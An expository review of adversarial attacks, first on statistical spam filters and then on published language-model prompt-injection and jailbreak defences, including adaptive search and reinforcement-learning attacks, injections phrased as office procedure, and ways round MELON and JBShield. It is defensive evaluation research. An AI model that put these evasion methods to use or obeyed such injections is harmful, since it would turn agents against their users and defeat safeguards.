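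Graham's statistical filter counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. From these counts it calculated the probability that a message containing the word was spam. For each new message, it combined the fifteen most extreme of these probabilities and treated the message as spam if the combined probability was above 90%. On his own mail it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false alarms.

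The standard form of the method is naive Bayes. For a message *x* made up of words *x*ᵢ, it calculates

log [P(spam | *x*) / P(ordinary | *x*)] = log [P(spam) / P(ordinary)] + Σ log [P(*x*ᵢ | spam) / P(*x*ᵢ | ordinary)]

The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam, which is zero when spam and ordinary mail are equally likely. Each word raises the total if it is more common in spam than in ordinary mail, and lowers it if it is less common. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent pieces of evidence.

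Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term on the right is zero, and a message contains three words that are each 20 times as likely to appear in spam as in ordinary mail. Each word adds log 20, or about 3.0, for a total of 9.0. A threshold of 90% probability corresponds to log-odds of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, so the filter blocks the message. To get it through, the sender needs to add at least seven words that are each three times as likely to appear in ordinary mail as in spam. Each of these subtracts about 1.1, so seven lower the total to 1.3, a probability of 79%, and the filter accepts the message with its sales pitch unchanged.

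Graham's own filter was less exposed to this trick. A typical spam contained more than fifteen words with a spam probability of 0.99, and mildly innocent words would not have displaced them from the fifteen that the filter counted. The sender would have needed words very typical of Graham's mail, such as "Lisp", a programming language. Such words differ between recipients, which is one reason Graham wanted every user to have a separately trained filter.

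### Misspellings, random words and pictures

According to Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering*, early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST", which basic filters could easily block. Senders then began to alter the telltale words. Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, a report on a talk by John Graham-Cumming, author of the filter POPFile, gives examples that a list of forbidden words misses, with an asterisk in the middle of a drug's name, a digit in place of a letter, or spaces between the letters.

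A statistical filter soon learns disguised spellings, because ordinary correspondents do not use them. Graham observed that a disguised obscenity was much stronger evidence of spam than the correctly spelt word. Breaking words up had the same effect. In *So Far, So Good*, a single letter S in the subject line has a spam probability of 94%. A new misspelling can still work for a while, since Graham's filter gave unknown words a spam probability of 0.4, which counts slightly towards the message being legitimate.

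Spammers added random strings of characters to evade filters that recognised copies of a known spam by a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. A different string in each copy gave each one a different checksum. The strings had little effect on filters that scored individual words, because a string that nobody had used before got a nearly neutral score.

Senders also tried padding their messages with random dictionary words. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a 2004 test of this on the POPFile filter, which let through only 0.04% of the padded messages. A word helps the sender only if it is more common in the recipient's ordinary mail than in spam, and few random words are.

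Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), compared padding spam with random dictionary words and padding it with common English words. They took one short spam advertising software, made 1,000 padded versions for each number of added words, and ran them through two filters. One filter, SpamBayes, classifies mail as spam, ordinary or unsure.

| Words added | Dictionary words: still marked spam | Dictionary words: passed as ordinary | Common words: still marked spam | Common words: passed as ordinary |
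|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 943 |
| 200 | 0 | 269 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 | 858 | 0 | 1,000 |

The other filter, CRM114, caught every version. Wittel and Wu suggest that the padding contained word sequences that CRM114 associated with spam. They did not report how many ordinary messages either filter flagged. Graham-Cumming also notes the criticism that the test emails had very little header information. Headers record the sender and the servers that handled a message. Most statistical filters rely on them heavily, so SpamBayes might have done better on complete emails.

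A word filter has almost nothing to read when a spammer puts the text inside a picture. *Trends in Combating Image Spam E-mails* (2012) reports that image spam surged in 2006 and made up more than half of all spam by early 2007. Graham had found that pictures did not get past his filter, because displaying one required certain formatting codes and usually a web link, all of which had very high spam probabilities. The volume of image spam suggests that many other filters used those clues less well.

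Some disguises have since become rare. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) looked for text that a filter would read differently from the recipient. It found 23 emails with hidden extra words, none later than 2011, and 186 in which invisible characters broke up suspicious words. These numbers are small but consistent with the view that padding stopped being worth the effort.

### Words chosen to look legitimate

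Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), calculated how many well-chosen words a sender would have to add. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up a weight for each word but sets the weights directly to separate spam from ordinary mail. Both thresholds allowed a 10% false positive rate, though some of it came from users' labelling mistakes.

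The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through. Where Lowd and Meek tried several sources of words, it shows the result for the source that worked best against each filter.

| How the sender chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Test messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Makes detection likelier | Makes detection likelier | None |
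| Common English words | 898 | 845 | None |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| The first helpful words found by testing the filter | 59 | 20 | 3,000–4,300 |
| The most helpful words found by testing the filter | 29 | 9 | 62,000–69,000 |

Adding random words backfired because most email was spam by then, and much of that spam already contained random words. The figures of 112 and 149 are somewhat optimistic for the sender because the best source of words depended on the filter. News articles worked best against naive Bayes and worst against maximum entropy, while postings from internet discussion groups did the reverse. A sender with no feedback would not know which to use.

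A developer comparing naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters on existing spam would have picked maximum entropy, because it missed 31% less spam at the same false positive rate. But some of that accuracy came from very large weights on particular words, and a sender who found those words needed only nine of them to get spam past the filter. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with smaller weights, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, though it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

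They also considered looking for lists of unrelated words, but rejected the idea because a sender could turn the list into plausible text, for example by using a language model to generate sentences from the words.

### How senders test a filter

The shortest word lists took thousands of tests to find. Graham-Cumming had shown in 2004 how a sender might learn the results of such tests. He sent 10,000 padded messages to one user, each with a remote image that signalled when the message was opened, and used the signals to find a small set of words that got spam through. Mail programs can prevent this by not loading remote images.

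*Master of Puppets* (2015), a study of the Cutwail network of hijacked computers, found that the network's control server ran a copy of SpamAssassin, a free and widely used spam filter. The operators ran each new template through this copy and adjusted the wording until the filter no longer flagged it. This is an adaptive attack in which criminals can make as many attempts as they like. Its weakness is that a private copy lacks a recipient's training data and the latest reports on bad senders.

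### Retraining as a reply

The only defence that Lowd and Meek found to work was retraining the filter often. Adding words from the best lists to spam cut the amount that naive Bayes blocked by 87% and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by 99.9%. They then retrained both filters with 5,000 more messages, in which the spam contained the added words, and gave these messages extra weight. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack, whether or not it contained the added words, because they stopped treating words that spammers overuse as signs of legitimate mail.

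The retraining messages have to include the disguise. When Wittel and Wu retrained SpamBayes on their original spam without padding, 735 of the 1,000 versions padded with 100 common words still passed the filter.

In the Hotmail experiment, the spam for retraining and the spam for the second test came from the same word lists. A sender who tested the retrained filter might have found new words. Lowd and Meek said they assumed and hoped that developers could retrain faster than senders could find new lists.

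Retraining can also make a filter worse. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 study by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who put common English words into the spam used to train a filter. Precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, because ordinary words had begun to count as signs of spam. Stern and colleagues proposed ignoring very common words or treating them as neutral, which limits the damage but discards some evidence.

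### A game between filter and sender

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which each side has costs and responds to the other. They tried to work out the filter's best reply in advance instead of waiting for new spam.

The sender moves first, against an ordinary naive Bayes filter. Let *c*ᵢ be the cost of adding word *i*, *g*ᵢ the amount by which it lowers the log-odds, and *G* the amount by which the message exceeds the threshold. The sender looks for the set of words that

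minimises Σ *c*ᵢ subject to Σ *g*ᵢ ≥ *G*

and uses it if the total cost is less than the gain from getting through. In the main experiment each word cost 1 and a delivered spam earned 20, so the sender could afford up to about 20 words. The best plan was to add the most innocent words first and stop as soon as the message passed.

The filter then takes this plan into account. When a message *x*′ arrives, the filter asks which spams the sender would have turned into exactly *x*′, and adds up their probabilities:

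P(*x*′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), over every spam *x* that the sender would change into *x*′

The sum includes *x*′ itself if the sender would have left it unchanged. If a sender stops at the first success, the disguised message only just passes the filter, and removing any added word would cause it to be blocked. The filter can therefore treat messages that pass this narrowly as suspicious.

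Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 481 spam messages and 2,412 ordinary messages from a mailing list for linguists. They counted a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed spam message.

| What the sender does | Spams missed by the ordinary filter | Spams missed by the filter that expects the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not reported |
| Adds innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

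When spam was padded, the ordinary filter went from catching four-fifths of it to none, while the new filter did about as well as without padding. Neither filter flagged more than two legitimate messages in any of these tests.

This success depends on the filter being built with knowledge of the sender's costs and exact method, and on the sender not knowing that the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns repeatedly, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the sender used as padding came to look suspicious, so the sender dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and the sender went back to them. A test in any single round would therefore have been misleading about the next.

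### Mail written by language models

Instead of padding a suspicious message with innocent words, spammers can have a language model reword the whole message. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo make old spam less aggressive and replace its typical spam vocabulary. They used only messages that SpamAssassin had caught in their original form. With full headers, 9.4% of the reworded messages passed the filter, and with most of the headers removed, 73.7% did. By comparison, replacing only individual words from a list of 750 typical spam terms got at most 0.4% through.

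The 73.7% comes from 137 messages. Without full headers, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam before anyone reworded it, and those misses make up most of the paper's higher figure of 95.8%. Josten and Weis used the filter's default settings and describe no training on local mail, so the test may be a poor guide to how well a filter works once it has learned from its users.

More recent experiments mostly concern phishing, mail that tricks people into giving up passwords or money, or installing malicious software. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) found that rewording emails with a language model lowered the performance of every detector tested, and that detectors that were themselves language models held up better than older kinds.

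In *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025), Opara and colleagues at Teesside University report sending 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o to three large email services. Yahoo let 10% through, Gmail 86% and Outlook 96%. The wording was the same for all three, so the large gap between Yahoo and the other two must come from differences in how the services filter mail.

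Machine-written mail can have recognisable marks. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reviews a detector that reached an F1 of 91% on 333 machine-written emails aimed at particular people, although its developers had trained it only on older phishing and harmless mail. Another detector in the same review identified almost 99% of machine-written phishing. Fluent spam may also keep the vocabulary of spam. An example in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) is grammatical throughout but offers 50% off everything and a free gift. A filter from 2002 would probably have learned to treat those phrases as signs of spam.

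Nearly all of this evidence comes from emails that researchers produced themselves. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 56 studies of machine-written phishing and describes only one as focused on phishing found in the wild. That study, by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, covered unsolicited and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. The team calibrated its detectors of AI writing on the assumption that people had written all the emails sent before ChatGPT was released (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025).

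The study estimated that by April 2025 language models had written at least 51% of the spam in the sample. The share was about 14% for attacks in which someone impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The change in writing is therefore visible in real mail, at least in spam. Barracuda also describes reworded versions of the same message, apparently sent to find out which would get past defences.

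It is less clear that the new wording gets more spam delivered. The study sampled only emails that Barracuda had already detected, so it could not measure how many machine-written ones had escaped. According to Columbia Engineering, the study's lead author thinks that attackers use AI mainly to remove typing and grammar mistakes, not to change their strategy, and that removing these mistakes makes spam harder to detect. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that a co-author, Asaf Cidon, was not very worried about AI-written spam as long as it remained text.

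### Evidence that rewording leaves unchanged

Filters also check where a message came from. A receiving server can look up the reputation of the sending computer and domain, and use authentication standards to check whether the domain named in the message authorised it. Rewriting the text doesn't affect either check. In the SpamAssassin experiment, the reworded messages passed almost eight times as often when most of the headers were missing, although the two sets of messages were not identical.

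Graham predicted in 2002 that senders would find it harder to make their headers look innocent than their text, because they would have to keep changing their equipment. The Cutwail operators' costs are consistent with this, since the hijacked computers that mattered most to them were those not yet on any blocklist.

Evidence about the sender helps less if the filter only adds it to the evidence from words, because enough innocent text can cancel any amount of suspicion about a sender in the log-odds formula. Lowd and Meek's filters used many features from message headers, but a few dozen well-chosen words outweighed them. A separate rule that rejects mail from a blocked source does not have this weakness. But an attacker who takes over an established account can send mail that passes authentication and benefits from the account's good reputation, so the filter has to rely on the content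 again.

### What gets past a working filter

Once a filter is in use, the attacks that reach people differ from the ones its developers tuned it on, even if no sender changes anything. Suppose 1,000 hostile emails arrive, of which 900 are crude and 100 look natural. The filter catches 99% of the crude ones and 40% of the others, so 9 crude and 60 natural-looking emails get through. Natural-looking attacks are 10% of what arrives and 87% of what people receive. In general, if family *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of arriving attacks and the filter catches a fraction *d*ᵢ of it, its share of the attacks that get through is

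*w*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ⱼ(1 − *d*ⱼ)

Graham describes a spam that his filter missed even though the sender had made no apparent effort to evade it. By chance, the advertisement contained the names of several programming languages and of one of Graham's friends, which were all common in his ordinary mail.

Senders then add to the effect by giving up methods that no longer work. Graham compared earlier anti-spam techniques to pesticides that produce resistant insects. Some crude methods survive, however. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman ran 169,274 spam emails from a five-year period through SpamAssassin's tests and distinguished techniques that die out from those that coexist with the filters that detect them.

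A developer who builds a new filter from the previous filter's archive of blocked mail starts with the wrong sample. In the example, 96% of the archive is crude attacks (891, against 40 natural-looking ones). A new filter could score very well on that archive without stopping any of the 60 natural-looking attacks that the previous filter let through.

The problem is worse if a filter trains on its own decisions, because it then learns the 60 missed emails as examples of ordinary mail. Graham's design avoided this with two delete buttons, one for ordinary messages and one for spam, so that users' corrections went into the training data. Retraining needs those corrections, but they come only from people who recognised the message as spam, so a phishing email that convinces its reader goes unreported.

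## What adaptive attacks found in published language-model defences

Before publishing, few developers of language-model defences tested them against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Many used only fixed collections of known attacks, and others ran a general search such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on twelve published defences, choosing a method to suit each one. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The paper appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a major computer security conference.

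### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study repeats the same four steps. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores each one by how the defended system responds, keeps the most promising, and uses them to improve the next proposals. The loop took four forms:

- **Gradient attacks** use the target's gradients to decide which tokens to replace, as GCG does. The team used this form against only one defence and considers it unreliable for text, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects.
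- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks. The model makes five attempts in a session, seeing the target's response and a score after each, and training then makes high-scoring attacks more likely. The attacking model had no safety training and could read how the defence worked.
- **Search** has a language model revise earlier attempts, while a program keeps a varied pool of the best ones. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.
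- **Human attackers** write and revise the inputs themselves.

The search attack used a second language model to rate each attempt from 1 to 10, so that partial success would raise the score. Nearly all early attempts fail, so a yes-or-no score would not distinguish between them, and the search would be little better than guessing.

An attacker can also learn to exploit the score. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it and raised the score without showing any real weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

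### Results for the twelve defences

Three of the defences only change the prompt. The first is prompt sandwiching, which the search beat more than 95% of the time. The second, Spotlighting, marks off trusted text with special delimiters. Ready-made attacks from AgentDojo had success rates as low as 1% against it, but the search raised the rate above 95%. The third, RPO, adds a protective prompt optimised against known and automatically generated jailbreaks. On HarmBench requests, reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

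Three others retrain the model. Circuit Breakers disrupts the internal activity that leads to harmful answers, and an attack using reinforcement learning succeeded against it on 100% of HarmBench requests. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. The attack on StruQ only had to make the model produce a set phrase, and it worked in every case the team tried. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, but the team's search reached 96%. All three defences trained the model on attacks produced by programs and existing search methods. In image recognition, adversarial training has worked better when it keeps searching for new worst cases as the network learns.

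Four of the defences are filters: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against the first three and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the defence flags the text as containing an injection. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some adaptive ones. The reinforcement-learning attacker also failed at first, so a test that stopped after the early rounds would have appeared to confirm their result. The attacker then found a few inputs that partly worked and refined them. The final attack redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it,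 and the target model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the agent's tools returned. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs, because the action then probably came from an injection. A search for successful injections, given no information about the second run, succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B because some injections happened to work only in the first run. When the attacker had the paper and the code, it wrote injections that applied only when the agent was not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

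### How much the underlying model matters

The detailed AgentDojo results show that a low static score can come from the model instead of the defence. The table gives the success rates of ready-made attacks and of the search, and the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed without an attack.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ready-made, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Ready-made, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
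|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every ready-made attack even without a defence, so the static test could not show whether any defence helped. A developer who tested Spotlighting on this model would have measured a perfect score and might have attributed it to the delimiters.

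The 1% success rate of ready-made attacks against Spotlighting has a similar explanation. It was measured with Spotlighting protecting MetaSecAlign, which allowed only 5% of these attacks on its own. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly reduced their success. The search beat the combination of Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign 99% of the time.

The search also succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini than the headline figures suggest. Its success rate was below 50% with Spotlighting or PIGuard, compared with 75% with no defence. Nasr and colleagues believe that running several searches in parallel would reach high success rates here too, but they did not test this. On Gemini, PIGuard resisted attacks but roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. A filter threshold that let the agent complete more of these tasks might have stopped fewer attacks.

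### Injections that read like office notes

Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's action as ordinary office procedure, such as a confirmation that an event organiser needed, an entry in a compliance log, or a step required before the agent could open a list of participants. They contained no command to ignore earlier instructions and nothing obviously harmful. The search also included encodings, foreign languages, computer code and imitation system messages. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategies new to the literature, so existing ones were enough once the attacker could adapt them to the defence.

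Attacks written in office language succeed partly because the detectors were trained on obvious attacks. Such messages are also hard for both filters and testers to classify, because whether one is an attack depends on what the user asked for. None of the four filters checks that directly. A filter given only the text would have to block many harmless messages to stop the hostile ones. Nasr and colleagues make this point about the detectors they tested, which already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

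### People against the search

The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. For each challenge, participants wrote text to plant in material that an agent would read. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the text and try again. Shorter attacks earned more points. Nobody told them that some of the agents had defences.

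Participants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Most submissions failed, however. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. At least one participant solved that challenge, though someone who saw only the 0.4% figure might think it was almost impossible.

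With other defences, the success rate per submission was often higher than with no defence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 28.8% with no defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. This is poor evidence that Spotlighting made the model easier to attack, because the two groups of submissions may have come from people with different skills, and some participants may have sent many near copies of an attack.

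Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. But up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had only one run, so the people as a group had the same advantage as a single attacker who makes repeated attempts.

The gap is much smaller when the search is compared with individual participants. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The contest is strong evidence that people could break all 29 scenarios, but it does little to show that a skilled person is a better attacker than the search.

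### Which objections survive

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing resources because, they argue, limited computing can make a weak defence look strong. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could defeat it in a day. This is a good way to test a developer's claim of security. But they did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, so their study leaves open whether a defence makes attacks expensive enough to deter ordinary criminals. The successful searches in these tests were usually short, with a median of between 13 and 110 queries for each pairing of model and defence.

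A more specific objection to the filter results is that the search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and an outsider would not normally see that score. This makes little difference for Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard, because anyone can download them and read the scores, much as the Cutwail operators tested spam on their own copy of SpamAssassin. The objection is stronger for Model Armor, which is proprietary. It is partly answered by the contest, where participants produced 123 successful injections in the contest's strictest setting without knowing that a detector might be present. However, they could watch the agent's reasoning, which few real attackers can do.

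Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are not comparable. An attack succeeded if it produced a harmful answer against Circuit Breakers, a set phrase against StruQ or an unauthorised action against MELON. The twelve defences therefore cannot be ranked by attack success rate, but each one still failed on a task of the kind it was meant to handle.

The static and adaptive attacks also differed in how many attempts they had. AgentDojo's ready-made test in the table uses one attack template, whereas the search could make 800 queries. Some of the increase could therefore come from the extra attempts rather than from learning about the defence, and the study has no control that separates the two.

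Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted material. An injection cannot add an action to such a plan, so the attack would have failed automatically in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems suit fewer tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. The twelve failures are evidence against defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text, but provide little evidence about designs that limit what the text can affect.

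### Learning from failures or just trying again

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, helps to show how much attackers gain from learning rather than from repeated tries. Three language models attacked each other and themselves in 21 scenarios. In each scenario, the defending model had a task and a rule to keep, such as not revealing a password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw all the earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round. The table shows how often an attack had succeeded by the end of the first round and by the end of the last.

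| Defending model | After 1 round | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Success was still rising in the final round.

On three of the scenarios, some attackers could see their earlier attempts and others could not. Both groups had a limit of 15 attempts. The attackers who saw their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and the others succeeded in none of 36. Repetition alone achieved very little here, although zero successes in 36 is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%.

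Jain and colleagues then replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests, unchanged, on all three models, as a static test would. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% on the other two. A collection of attacks that beat earlier models can therefore make a new model look safe even when a fresh attack would succeed.

The overall rates also hid opposite weaknesses in the two defending models. In a larger run with Opus as the attacker, the defending Opus revealed a secret in 38 of 60 contests and Gemini in 12. When the attacker forged a change to a reviewer's score for a research paper, Gemini accepted it in 47 of 60 contests and Opus in none.

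The result depends on the defender having no memory of earlier attempts. In a separate experiment, giving the defender memory of the conversation lowered attack success from 57.4% to 31.5%. An attacker who can open a new session for each attempt avoids this, but many real attackers have to continue the same conversation or wait for an agent to read another email.

A simple prompt protected against some adaptive attacks but not others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In the forged-review scenario they fell from 13 of 45 to none, but attacks on the secret succeeded 18 times out of 45 with or without the paragraph.

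### Defences that look good only on ready-made attacks

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues ran ready-made and adaptive injections against seven defences, all of which Nasr and colleagues had also tested. For each defence, they took the most successful attack of each kind. On the small model Qwen3-4B, these highest success rates averaged 21.7% for ready-made attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the two averages was 11.5 percentage points.

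The ready-made attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered only 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. That choice could exaggerate the gap between the two success rates, but the results for the undefended model suggest that it does not explain the largest failures. This table gives the average success rate on Qwen3-4B for the five ready-made attacks and for the six adaptive ones, along with the highest adaptive rate.

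| Defence | Ready-made, average | Adaptive, average | Adaptive, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

The adaptive attacks were, on average, no more successful than the ready-made ones against a model with no defence. PIGuard stopped nearly all the ready-made attacks but, on average, gave no protection against the adaptive ones, whereas MetaSecAlign kept much of its benefit. A developer who saw only the results for the ready-made attacks would have had no reason to prefer either defence.

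MetaSecAlign's highest attack success rate in He's test was 25%, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues measured. The two results do not conflict, because Nasr and colleagues used a larger model and different cases, and allowed 800 queries instead of the 200 in He's version of the search. He's test had only 40 cases, so each one changes a rate by 2.5 points.

He et al. attribute these failures to the fact that each defence looks for signs of an injection in the text or in its effect on the model, and an attacker can reword the text until those signs disappear. Their own defence, RETA, trains the agent to check before each action whether it follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite.

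The adaptive search still succeeded in 50% of cases against a version trained only on ready-made attacks. Training on attacks that an automated attacker had found reduced this to 17.5%, and the full method reduced it to 7.5%. The training attacks had to be varied. In a pilot experiment, the automated attacker kept reusing two templates, and training on its output raised the success rate of one unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

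None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA more than 10% of the time. This evaluation was a better test than most of the original twelve defences had faced, but RETA's developers ran it themselves and used no human attackers. Under adaptive attack, the agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks with RETA (55.8%) than with MetaSecAlign (69.2%).

The same contrast appears for jailbreaks on a recent model. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi et al., 2026) tested guard models with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Llama Guard 3 reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%, and of prepared jailbreaks from 25.6% to 8.2%. It reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks less, from 98% to 97.9% for AutoDAN-Turbo and from 50% to 39.9% for X-Teaming.

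Changing the model made more difference than adding the guard. With no defence, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 30.3% of the time on GLM-5.2 and 19.4% on Kimi K3. Le and colleagues also report much lower rates for their own defence, which writes a new rule after each successful attack that a judging model detects. On DeepSeek, it held the two attacks to 17.8% and 7.8%. As with RETA, no one without a stake in the defence has yet tried to break it.

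### When the developers' own adaptive attack is too weak

JBShield shows why attacks by outsiders matter. This jailbreak detector uses a language model's internal activity to calculate two scores, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers ran an adaptive version of GCG against it on Llama-3-8B and reported a 0% success rate. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), that attack tried to lower the harm score and raise the jailbreak score, but the developers did not describe its objective in detail or release the code.

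Derya and Sunar built their attack in stages, using 100 HarmBench requests. They first used suffixes that suppressed the model's tendency to refuse, but the detector caught nearly all of them, and at most 6.1% succeeded. Lowering only the harm score worked only 50% of the time, because many prompts that escaped the detector no longer drew a harmful answer. The final attack both suppressed refusal and lowered the harm score, and it succeeded 53.4% of the time in its best setting.

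In that setting, the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every suffix, but the harm score always fell below its own. JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores exceed their thresholds, so the attacker needed to lower only one. Recalibrating the detector with between 10 and 50 examples of each type did not fix this, because the weakness lay in the rule for combining the scores.

The 53.4% counts only the 88 requests for which the search produced a suffix, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the original 100. Against the full system, which also alters the model's internal activity when it detects a problem, the attack's best success rate was 30.7%. The attacker had complete access to the model and the defence, and all the tests used one model with 8 billion parameters. The suffixes may also look like ordinary GCG gibberish, in which case a perplexity filter could catch them as crude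 attacks even though they pass as natural with JBShield.

Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem in image defences in 2020, when stronger attacks broke defences whose developers had already tried adaptive testing. Derya and Sunar propose a replacement that compares activity across several layers of the model. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation, but they too were testing their own defence.

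### AI agents as testers

The attack on JBShield and the stronger of the two attacks on MELON required a person or a model to analyse how the defence worked. Few developers have a specialist who can do this for every new defence, so researchers have tried using AI agents.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can break published image defences. The agent receives a defence's code and must produce 1,000 altered images within the usual limit on pixel changes. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on these images falls below half its normal level. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from real research code and 24 from a teaching course, in which known defences had been rewritten to be easy to analyse.

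An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching examples but only 13% of the real implementations. (The paper's counts for the 13% figure vary between 6 and 9 out of 51.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real implementations (21%) but fewer of the teaching examples (54%). Anyone who tested the agents only on the teaching examples would therefore have overestimated their ability and picked the wrong model for real work.

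Most of the difficulty came before the attack. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack then worked on 13, and an iterative one on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right remedy, although researchers had published several in 2018.

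All these scores come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Agents have since become much better at working with unfamiliar code, so the 79% failure rate on real defences is probably out of date. Agents have also begun to improve the attack algorithms, which *Claudini* (2026) describes as a step towards fully automated adaptive testing.

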